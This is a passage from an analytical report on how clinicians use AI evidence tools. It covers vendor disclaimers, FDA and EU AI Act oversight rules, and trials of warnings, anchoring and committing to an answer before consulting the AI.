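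OpenEvidence's terms fit poorly with how doctors use it. The terms describe its services as "in no way intended" to recommend a particular therapy, yet a third of physicians' queries concern treatment and management. Under one clause, readers are to use the content only as prescribed by their own health care provider, which makes no sense when the reader is a doctor. Lawyers probably wrote this text to protect the company as broadly as possible, and it gives doctors little help in deciding what to check.

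According to DynaMed's terms, licensed medical professionals have reviewed the reference text but not the AI output. DynaMed also advises doctors to read the product information for every drug they prescribe. According to epocrates' terms, its interaction checker compares drugs two at a time, so it can miss a problem that arises only when a patient takes three or more.

A doctor is unlikely to see these terms while she works. She accepts OpenEvidence's terms by using the service, and the link to them is at the bottom of the page. Terms of use also don't show what appears beside an answer, so a hospital has to check the screen on both phones and computers. It should also read the current terms, because all three companies can change them at any time. A hospital that subscribes to DynaMed may have its own contract, which overrides the public terms where the two conflict, but a doctor who signs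 up for a free tool has no such contract.

Disclaimers may also protect companies less than their wording suggests. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have also punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI tool had invented without checking them.

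The lawyers' position is closer to a doctor's, since both have a professional duty to get things right. A doctor who prescribed a wrong dose could hardly defend herself by saying that the tool came with a warning that it might be wrong, and the warning might even count against her.

### The FDA's condition of independent review

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one published only three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria it interprets are part of the law, and software must meet all of them:

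1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results, studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation.

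An AI evidence tool could plausibly meet all four criteria in the heart failure example. The doctor types in the eGFR as a single number, which counts as medical information (a continuous stream of readings from a monitor would not). The tool then recommends a starting dose. Software that issues a specific directive fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One FDA example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for the clinician to consider. The tool could meet the fourth criterion by showing the label and the trials behind the dose. This is only one reading of the guidance, and the FDA could view a particular product differently.

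A disclaimer alone would not satisfy the fourth criterion, because a warning to be careful doesn't let a doctor review the basis of a recommendation. In this respect, the law requires more than the vendors' terms do. But the criterion concerns whether the software is intended to make that review possible, and doctors may still not do it. Even if a tool shows all its sources, some users may open them only when an answer surprises them.

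The agency also recommends that the software or its labelling include plain-language information on the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how the developers built and validated it, and its known limitations, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training. A doctor would learn far more from this than from "may contain errors". The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the companies' secrecy about how they build their tools.

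Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth criterion because the clinician may be unable to independently review the basis for its output. The FDA gives automation bias as part of the reason but has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Covington, a law firm, also notes that the guidance does not address AI. An emergency physician who asks about an overdose may therefore be using a tool outside the exemption, depending on what the vendor intended the tool for.

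### The EU AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. A hospital that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

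The article doesn't prescribe a disclaimer, but a vendor might argue that one helps users stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is the weakest safeguard in the duty, since a doctor can understand automation bias and still accept a wrong dose. The duty also covers users' ability to interpret and override the output, which requires more of the system's design.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, it is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

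The later date probably matters more for AI evidence tools, because medical device law is in Annex I, while Annex III's health entries cover matters such as emergency triage and health insurance. If a tool counts as a medical device and needs outside certification, Article 14 should apply to it from August 2028. If it is neither such a device nor listed in Annex III, Article 14 may never apply. AKOS also mentions a mechanism for limiting the Act in certain sectors, so hospitals should check again which rules apply before those dates.

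### California's rule on messages to patients

Some US states require disclaimers on AI output, but mostly to inform patients. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law doesn't cover answers that doctors get from AI for their own use.

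It also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. This is sensible if reviewers catch the mistakes, but in the study by Biro and colleagues, most of the primary care physicians missed significant errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. A reviewed message can therefore still contain an error and carry no warning.

### A randomised trial in medical students

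Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a typical disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three short cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always disagreed with their choice and gave reasons for the other diagnosis. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". All students could then change their answers.

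Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio for changing with the warning versus without it was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 means no difference.

That interval is very wide. Applied to a 15.3% rate of changing, its limits, odds ratios of 0.46 and 2.59, give rates of about 8% and 32%. These rates are approximate because the analysis also adjusted for differences between students. The results are therefore compatible with a warning that halves or doubles the rate at which students follow ChatGPT. The title's claim that warnings "fail" is stronger than the results support.

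The trial needed to be larger, according to the sample-size formula for a seeded-error test. Detecting a fall from 15% to 7.5% takes about 275 independent decisions per group. If each student makes three decisions, and those decisions have a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need about 128 students per group, or 256 in all. Detecting a smaller fall, such as from 15% to 12%, would take a far larger trial.

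Few students followed the advice in either group, so there was little overreliance for a warning to reduce. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust further. They cite the weight of advice, which was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. But when there are only two answers, the weight of advice is 1 for a student who switches and 0 for one who doesn't, so its average is the share who switched. Many earlier studies asked for numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way towards the advice, so the comparison with 0.30 is rough.

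The trial also can't show whether the warning improved judgment. Because the researchers designed each case so that both diagnoses were plausible, ChatGPT's advice was never clearly wrong. Whether a student switched or refused therefore doesn't show if they were overreliant or right. Measuring overreliance would have required cases with a correct answer and some advice that contradicted it.

In a secondary result, among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and it concerns only students who had already rejected the advice. Still, a warning that made doctors explain their reasoning could be useful even if it rarely changed their first choice.

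### Other studies of general warnings

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with errors by conversational AI and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. The evidence for this is limited, because only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer. One is the trial by Kiyak and colleagues. In another, providing sources and a disclaimer together made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not change how much specific false claims influenced them.

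A warning could fail because, as the X-ray experiment showed, people can think less of AI advice and still rely on it just as much.

*But it sounded confident*, a study of how people use chatbots for medical decisions, found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and lay people's willingness to seek a second opinion. In the scenario about a rash, which participants saw as low-risk, a disclaimer made no difference. In written comments, participants nevertheless asked for clearer statements of the chatbot's limits. People may like warnings that don't change what they do, so a survey of doctors' preferences would be a poor way to choose a warning. The findings may not predict how doctors would behave, because the study measured what people said they would do and lay people have much less to check an answer against than doctors have.

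No published randomised trial appears to have tested a disclaimer on practising clinicians. None of the 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues did so. A hospital that wants to know whether a disclaimer works would have to run its own seeded-error test and show the disclaimer to half of the participants.

### How often language models add disclaimers

A language model can also write a disclaimer into the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that newer models do this much less often. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onwards 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, repeating each question three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical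 advice, not advice to see a doctor.

| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The direction of the trend is fairly convincing, but its size depends heavily on the choice of models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The averages for 2023 and 2025 weight each model equally. If the 2024 average does too, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for more than six of its 7.5 percentage points. The other eight models released that year averaged about 1%.

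Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like a mistake, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to about 41% of its image answers, and the paper's results for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

Disclaimers were also rare in answers about drug safety and interactions, where a prescribing doctor would have most use for a reminder. Across all years, they appeared in only 2.5% of these answers, compared with 12.6% of answers about mental health. Sharma and colleagues recommend making disclaimers compulsory in all medical output. They found that disclaimers have become rarer, but didn't test whether disclaimers make anyone safer.

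Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) compared what language models tell clinicians and patients in *Curbside Chatbots*. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. They paired each version with five questions and sent every combination to each of 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers. Another model recorded which answers contained a disclaimer.

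Only 6% of answers to clinicians included a statement that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, compared with 14% of answers to patients and caregivers. Models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. The second comparison is less reliable because the human coders who checked a sample often disagreed about what counted as a recommendation to consult a professional. In an answer to a clinician, such a recommendation may also be ordinary medical advice, such as a referral to a specialist.

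Telling a doctor to see a doctor is of little use, so some difference between the warnings given to clinicians and to patients is reasonable. But the possibility of error is just as relevant to clinicians, and they may receive advice that is easier to act on. Answers about obsessive-compulsive disorder included a dose in 80 of 211 mentions of two antipsychotics when addressed to clinicians, but in only 4 of 82 when addressed to patients and caregivers. A wrong dose does harm only if someone prescribes it, which clinicians can do.

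Models varied widely around these averages. Twenty-one of the 41 included the statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. That model contributes about two of the six percentage points for clinicians. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer or generation, so the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured may not have continued. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, yet Grok 4.3 gave them in more than half of its answers to patients and caregivers. However, the two studies used different questions and counting methods, and mental health questions have tended to attract more disclaimers.

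Both studies sent questions to the models through APIs, so their results don't include any fixed notice that a product displays around the answer, such as the warning below ChatGPT's text box. A company can remove disclaimers from the answers and still show one on every screen. Neither study tested an AI evidence tool built for clinicians, so the results don't show how often a doctor using OpenEvidence or Dyna AI sees a warning.

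### Habituation and candour

People respond less to a signal they meet repeatedly without consequence, an effect called habituation. A doctor who sees the same warning beside every answer mostly sees it beside correct ones, so as she comes to trust the tool, she also learns that she can safely ignore the warning.

Hospital clinicians are likely to become habituated to disclaimers, since electronic prescribing systems already show them many alerts. In a review of drug safety alerts, Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Some of those overrides were sensible because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so the figures don't measure habituation alone. A disclaimer in small print is presumably even easier to ignore than an alert, because it doesn't interrupt the doctor.

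Direct evidence for AI disclaimers is very weak. In an exploratory survey, *The Transparency Trap*, high-school student Todkar (2026) asked 52 members of the public to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. Among the texts about AI, those with a banner scored 3.11 out of 5 and those with no disclaimer scored 3.12, which Todkar interprets as a sign that people have learned to ignore banners.

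People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at about 3 out of 5, so the ratings can't have reflected only the disclaimer's effect. Each participant also read only about ten texts in a single session. Testing habituation would require following the same people for weeks and comparing their early and late responses to the warning.

Todkar also suggests that a warning can increase trust because readers take it as a sign of honesty. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence. A human adviser who admits uncertainty often does deserve more trust than one who never does, but a fixed disclaimer appears with every answer, so it doesn't show that the model has detected a weakness in a particular one.

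The evidence that a warning can increase trust consists of a few open comments from lay people. The trial by Kiyak and colleagues is a slightly better test, because if the warning increased trust, more of the students who saw it should have followed ChatGPT. Students followed ChatGPT at almost the same rate with and without the warning, but the interval around the difference is too wide to rule out such an effect.

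### What a fixed warning can tell a doctor

Even a doctor who reads the warning every time learns nothing from it about which answers are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is wrong, given that it has a warning, is

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(warning)

If every answer carries a warning, seeing it doesn't change the probability that a particular answer is wrong, because P(warning | wrong) and P(warning) are both 1. The warning could still correct a doctor who thinks the tool never makes mistakes, but after that it can only make her more suspicious of every answer.

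A clinician who becomes more suspicious of AI summaries will check them more, but her checks won't be aimed at the errors, and untargeted checks can take hours for each error they catch. She may also start to reject good advice.

Disclaimers that appear on only some answers could be more useful than disclaimers on every answer, but only if they appear more often on the wrong ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented cases of eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few to settle this, but they give doctors little reason to assume that an answer without a disclaimer is safer. Warnings designed to vary with the answer are a separate safeguard.

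A fixed warning can also be more specific. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task, none of them clinical. The note in epocrates' terms about comparing drugs two at a time is a warning of this kind, although few doctors will read it there. For an AI evidence tool, the equivalent might be "This answer may leave out warnings from the drug label. Check the label before prescribing." A doctor could still get used to this warning, but she would know from it which five-minute check to make, and that check would have been the right one in the heart failure example.

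## Using AI output as a starting point

Clinicians often hear that they should treat an AI summary as a starting point. This can mean reading the AI's answer first and then checking it, or committing to their own view first and then consulting the AI. Committing first probably makes clinicians defer less to wrong AI answers. But the two main experiments comparing the two orders found little difference in overall accuracy, and physicians who commit first still give up many correct answers.

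### Reading first and committing first

Most doctors will read the tool's answer before writing down their own, because that is how a search box works. The doctor types a question, reads the answer and, if she follows the advice to check the sources, opens some of them. She then has to find faults in a finished text. If she instead writes down a provisional answer before she sees the tool's, she has to explain any differences between the two.

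Differences between a physician's first answer and the AI's help show where the errors are. The counts from the CORA study, in which physicians answered first, imply that CORA was wrong in at least 22% of the decisions where the two differed and in at most 8.5% of those where they agreed. A doctor who checks only the disagreements therefore finds more errors in the time she spends. CORA was still right in most of the disagreements, so a difference is a reason to look something up rather than keep her own answer.

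### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or idea one encounters. In a classic demonstration published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. The 55-point gap between the starting numbers had no bearing on the question, yet it produced a 20-point gap between the median estimates, about 36% as large.

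AI summaries are usually correct, so a doctor who moves towards their answer is mostly acting sensibly. But starting from that answer can make her check it less thoroughly. Suppose the tool wrongly gives 49/51 mg as the starting dose of sacubitril/valsartan for a patient with an eGFR of 25. The doctor opens the drug label, sees that most patients start on 49/51 mg, and stops reading because the label seems to agree. If she had first considered that poor kidney function might call for a lower dose, she would have looked for the paragraph on kidney impairment.

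She checked the answer, as the advice asks, but reading it first determined what she looked for. Reading first may therefore strengthen the uncritical acceptance that the advice is meant to prevent.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's weakens this influence but does not remove it. In the CORA study, physicians who had already recorded a correct answer abandoned it in more than a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate on their own and a later one with AI advice. The average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning that they moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's. They also appeared to give the AI more weight under time pressure, which suggests that a first answer protects busy doctors less.

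### AI as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training, worked through up to six written cases in one-hour online sessions. They used a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a clinician.

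In the first-opinion group (27 physicians, 108 cases), physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the second-opinion group (43 physicians, 146 cases), they answered first, using conventional resources such as UpToDate or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. In both groups, the AI could produce a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale.

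| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the AI's. The figure for AI alone comes from 30 sampled responses, and the abstract gives it as 90%, apparently a rounded median. Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did without it, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The 3-point gap between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more.

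Physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16) on the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps. This gain doesn't by itself justify reading the AI's answer first, because when the AI scores 87% alone and physicians score 75%, a physician can raise her score simply by deferring more. The AI's answers contained no planted errors, so the trial could show little about how deferring affects accuracy when the AI is wrong.

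The second-opinion group gives some idea of that harm, because its physicians recorded an answer before and after seeing the AI's output. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose in 52 cases by a total of 102 points and fell in 12 cases by a total of 13. The 13 points lost are a rough measure of the harm, since a physician can also make a good answer worse without the AI's influence. The harm can't be estimated this way for the first-opinion group, because its physicians never gave an unaided answer.

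For the same reason, the trial can't show whether physicians anchored on the AI. Everett and colleagues suspect that AI answers are more persuasive when they come first, and cite earlier radiology studies that found this. Physicians who see the AI's answer first can still catch its mistakes. One physician in the first-opinion group noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the physician pointed this out, the AI replied that it had been wrong.

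### When the model follows the clinician

Everett and colleagues did find that the model anchored on the physician's answers. The figures that Amoei and colleagues cite come from Everett and colleagues' later analysis of 58 sampled cases. The model's diagnoses overlapped completely with the physician's in 48% of cases when the model answered second and 3% when it answered first. For the suggested next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample came from only two of the six written cases, but the difference in the diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance.

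The model had system instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Asking a chatbot to ignore a physician's opinion is therefore an unreliable way to get an independent second opinion.

Lopez and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 61 published case records and 21 versions of eight models. A model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of simulations before the model saw the clinician's reasoning and in 93.5% afterward. Expert reasoning helped every version include the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although some of this gain came from models repeating what they had read. Misleading reasoning made 14 of the 21 versions significantly worse.

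A doctor who decides on an answer before consulting an AI tool should leave that answer out of her question. She can type "What is the starting dose of sacubitril/valsartan with an eGFR of 25, in a patient taking enalapril?" without mentioning the dose she has in mind. Once the tool has answered, she can add her own view and ask for the best evidence against it.

### The Columbia study

The study of nearly 800 people that Columbia DBMI described appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments. In one, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for a wider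 range of skin conditions. Each participant saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two or three of them.

The study randomly assigned people to give their first answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. To equalise the effort, everyone answered twice, so those who saw the suggestion first had to reconsider each image with it hidden. The study also randomly assigned participants to one of four ways of presenting the suggestion, including one with an explanation written by a language model.

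Seeing the AI first made no significant difference to the accuracy of second answers among lay people or physicians, but it did seem to increase deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave correct final answers only on images where the AI was right. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment for other differences. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the groups that received a language model's explanations.

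That figure is imprecise. With 153 physicians split among eight combinations of order and presentation, each group had about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. A 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 30 points either way.

The definition of deference also counts physicians who didn't know the answer. Without AI, physicians' first-listed diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still get all of 2.5 images wrong about 74% of the time (0.885^2.5) and be counted as deferential. This may largely explain why deferential physicians had scored worse at the outset. It doesn't explain the difference between the two orders, since who saw the AI first was random.

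When physicians answered first, wrong advice hardly reduced their accuracy, partly because few of their initial answers were correct.

Xu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit first, but that is too strong for such an imprecise effect, which didn't change overall accuracy. However, according to the preprint's abstract, both groups did worse when the AI came first and was wrong. Committing first still looks like the better choice where a wrong answer could do serious harm, because it seems to sacrifice little accuracy.

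### Suggestions during the consultation

Some tools offer suggestions while the doctor is still talking to the patient, which leaves her no obvious moment to commit to her own judgment first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one of these tools. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened and displayed an updated list of possible diagnoses, with suggested questions and examinations. It retrieved information from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, so it is more like an AI evidence tool than most systems in these experiments. The affiliations listed on the paper include the company that makes the assistant.

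After adjustment, the doctors had a correct diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. To look for overreliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the consultations where doctors couldn't see it. They then counted how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's error in consultations where its leading suggestions were wrong.

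The first diagnosis matched the assistant's error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when doctors could see the assistant, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The hidden condition provides a baseline that many experiments lack. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway, because difficult cases mislead both doctors and software. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a difference of that size would take about 140 consultations with an assistant error per group, nearly three times as many as the study had.

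The assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, but in the easiest quarter doctors did 7.7 points worse with it than without it. That drop could be a sign of overreliance, but the comparison was bound to favour the unassisted doctors. The researchers defined the easiest cases as those where unassisted doctors had done best, and some of those good results were luck.

Cusacovich and colleagues did not test a version that waits for the doctor's own list. Waiting could matter more here than with a written question, because a wrong early suggestion may lead the doctor to ask about that disease. The software then bases its next suggestions on a conversation that includes those questions.

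### Cognitive forcing in the classroom and on the screen

Requiring a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think before accepting advice. In medicine, the term already meant a mental habit: recognising situations where quick judgment fails and deliberately switching to slower, analytic reasoning. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry argued that teaching students this habit would reduce their errors.

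Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), tested that idea on 191 final-year medical students in Canada. The first 145 attended a 90-minute seminar, and the next 46 were given that time for private study. The seminar covered two traps: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and choosing a common disease over the uncommon one that fits. More than three weeks later, all the students took a computer-based examination that contained both traps.

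The training made no significant difference. In cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second. When the correct diagnosis was an uncommon disease, 45% of each group found it. The students were not randomly assigned, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so a small benefit is possible.

Other evidence on training is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer errors on written cases after training in such strategies. Norman (2016) concludes in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

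*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three software designs meant to make people think for themselves before accepting an AI's answer. One required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, one made them wait for the AI's answer, and one showed it only on request. The 199 participants were choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals, a task very different from clinical work.

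Buçinca and colleagues found that the three designs, as a group, significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

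These results are compatible with those of Sherbino and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. The students had to remember a lesson for weeks, recognise the trap and correct their own first impression, and no AI was involved. The participants choosing ingredients had nothing to remember because the software imposed the step on every decision. The step was meant to prevent them from accepting bad advice, an error a person can avoid just by forming an opinion beforehand. Amoei and colleagues cite the seminar as a failure of cognitive forcing but recommend that clinicians record their judgment before seeing the model's, which is consistent only if the two kinds of forcing are treated as distinct.

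A third study suggests that software enforcement alone is not enough. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) made doctors and students complete an on-screen checklist called SLOW after each of ten written cases. Participants had to answer whether they were sure, what was lacking, what the opposite view would be and what the worst case was. Checklist users got an average of 2.8 cases right and the control group 3.1, but the difference was not significant. Only 76 of 300 recruits gave usable answers, so the trial was smaller than planned.

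The checklist users did not take significantly longer than the control group, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether they just clicked through it. Doctors who tried the checklist in separate interviews liked it and thought it made them more careful, but it didn't work. Users disliked the designs that did work, so staff preferences are as poor a guide to effectiveness here as they are with disclaimers.

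### A phrase on the screen and a rule in the software

No published trial appears to have tested the words "use this as a starting point" alone. The closest test is the trial of a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning in medical students, which found no effect but couldn't rule out a large one. Everett and colleagues encouraged all their participants to challenge the AI and reminded them that it could be wrong. Because both groups heard this, their trial can't show whether it helped.

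Advising clinicians to use AI output as a starting point may do little to prevent overreliance. The advice doesn't specify an order of steps, so a doctor who reads an answer, glances at one source and prescribes can honestly believe she has followed it.

Software that enforces the order would hide the AI's answer until the doctor had entered her own provisional answer. It would keep her answer from the model until the model had answered, then show both answers side by side. A hospital could use the stored provisional answers to calculate RAIR and RSR.

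Without enforcement, some clinicians will skip the step of writing down their own answers before consulting the AI. Six of the 43 physicians in Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group didn't follow the instructions in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. They were volunteers who had just watched a demonstration and had a member of the research team on hand, so doctors in a busy clinic would probably skip the step more often.

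Enforcement also has limits, because a doctor can type "unsure" every time or, if the hospital's tool annoys her, open a free one on her phone. It would therefore be sensible to require a first answer only for questions where an error could be serious, such as those about doses. *To Trust or to Think* calls for more research on how much forcing to use and when.

A milder option is to withhold part of the AI's reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and the other on correcting spelling and grammar. Neither task resembles reading a literature summary, where missing information is already the main danger.

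### One question, both ways

Suppose a doctor asks about the woman with heart failure, and the tool makes both errors, giving 49/51 mg as the starting dose and leaving out the 36-hour gap after enalapril. The times below are guesses.

| Step | Reading first | Committing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types the question (30 seconds) | Writes "Lower dose for kidneys? Gap after enalapril?" (20 seconds) |
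| 2 | Reads the answer and writes nothing (40 seconds) | Types the question without her own view (30 seconds) |
| 3 | Opens the label, sees 49/51 mg and stops (60 seconds) | Reads the answer and notes two differences, the dose and the missing gap (60 seconds) |
| 4 | Writes a prescription for 49/51 mg | Looks up both points in the label and writes "24/26 mg, 36 hours after last enalapril" (2 minutes) |
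| Time before prescribing | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 3 minutes 50 seconds |

A more careful doctor could read the AI summary first and still search the label for "renal" and "ACE inhibitor", but her own note prompts her to run those searches. The note is especially useful for catching omissions, because she can see that it contains a question the tool didn't answer.

The note won't reveal a mistake that the doctor and the tool both make, because their answers will match. She should check a dose against the drug label even when the two agree.

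The extra time in this example is 100 seconds, most of it spent looking things up. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who committed first took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a significant difference. The figure was 92 seconds without the six who departed from the instructions. At 40 queries a month, this would add between 38 minutes and about an hour. Those physicians had to write out three diagnoses with evidence for and against each, so a one-line note should take much less time.

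### When the doctor has no view to commit

A surgeon who has never prescribed sacubitril/valsartan has no dose in mind. This is common because many of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence fall outside their specialty. If the software requires her to answer anyway, she will have to guess and may then anchor on her guess.

Instead, she can write down what the answer has to cover, which requires knowing the patient but not the drug. Her patient has an eGFR of 25 and takes enalapril, so her note might read "Dose at this kidney function? Safe with enalapril?" If the answer addresses only one of these questions, she knows it is incomplete. She could also read the drug label or an edited reference first and form a view from that, which takes longer but gives her a source that doesn't depend on the AI.

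No trial appears to have tested such a list of requirements. The failure of the SLOW checklist is a reason for caution, though its questions were general ones about the doctor's thinking rather than about the facts of one patient's case. A list of requirements also won't reveal a danger unrelated to the facts she wrote down, such as a history of angioedema that she didn't think to mention.

The physicians in the Columbia study were close to this position, since so few of their unaided diagnoses were right. The AI's suggestions raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. So a doctor with no view of her own can gain a great deal from the AI's answer, provided she checks the important details against another source before acting on them. Software that requires a first answer should let her record that she doesn't have one, and could then show her the relevant section of the drug label alongside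 the summary.

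## Signals attached to each answer

A doctor who can't check every AI answer needs to know which ones to check. A signal that varies from one answer to the next can help her choose. It may be a confidence colour, a set of links, an explanation, a visible contradiction or a grade for the quality of the evidence. If wrong answers tend to have a different signal from right ones, she can spend her time on the answers most likely to be wrong. A fixed warning doesn't help her choose, because it appears beside every answer.

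A doctor may check an answer less when its signal looks reassuring. A signal's effect on overreliance therefore depends on how many errors it misses and how doctors respond to the ones it catches.

### How many errors a flag has to catch

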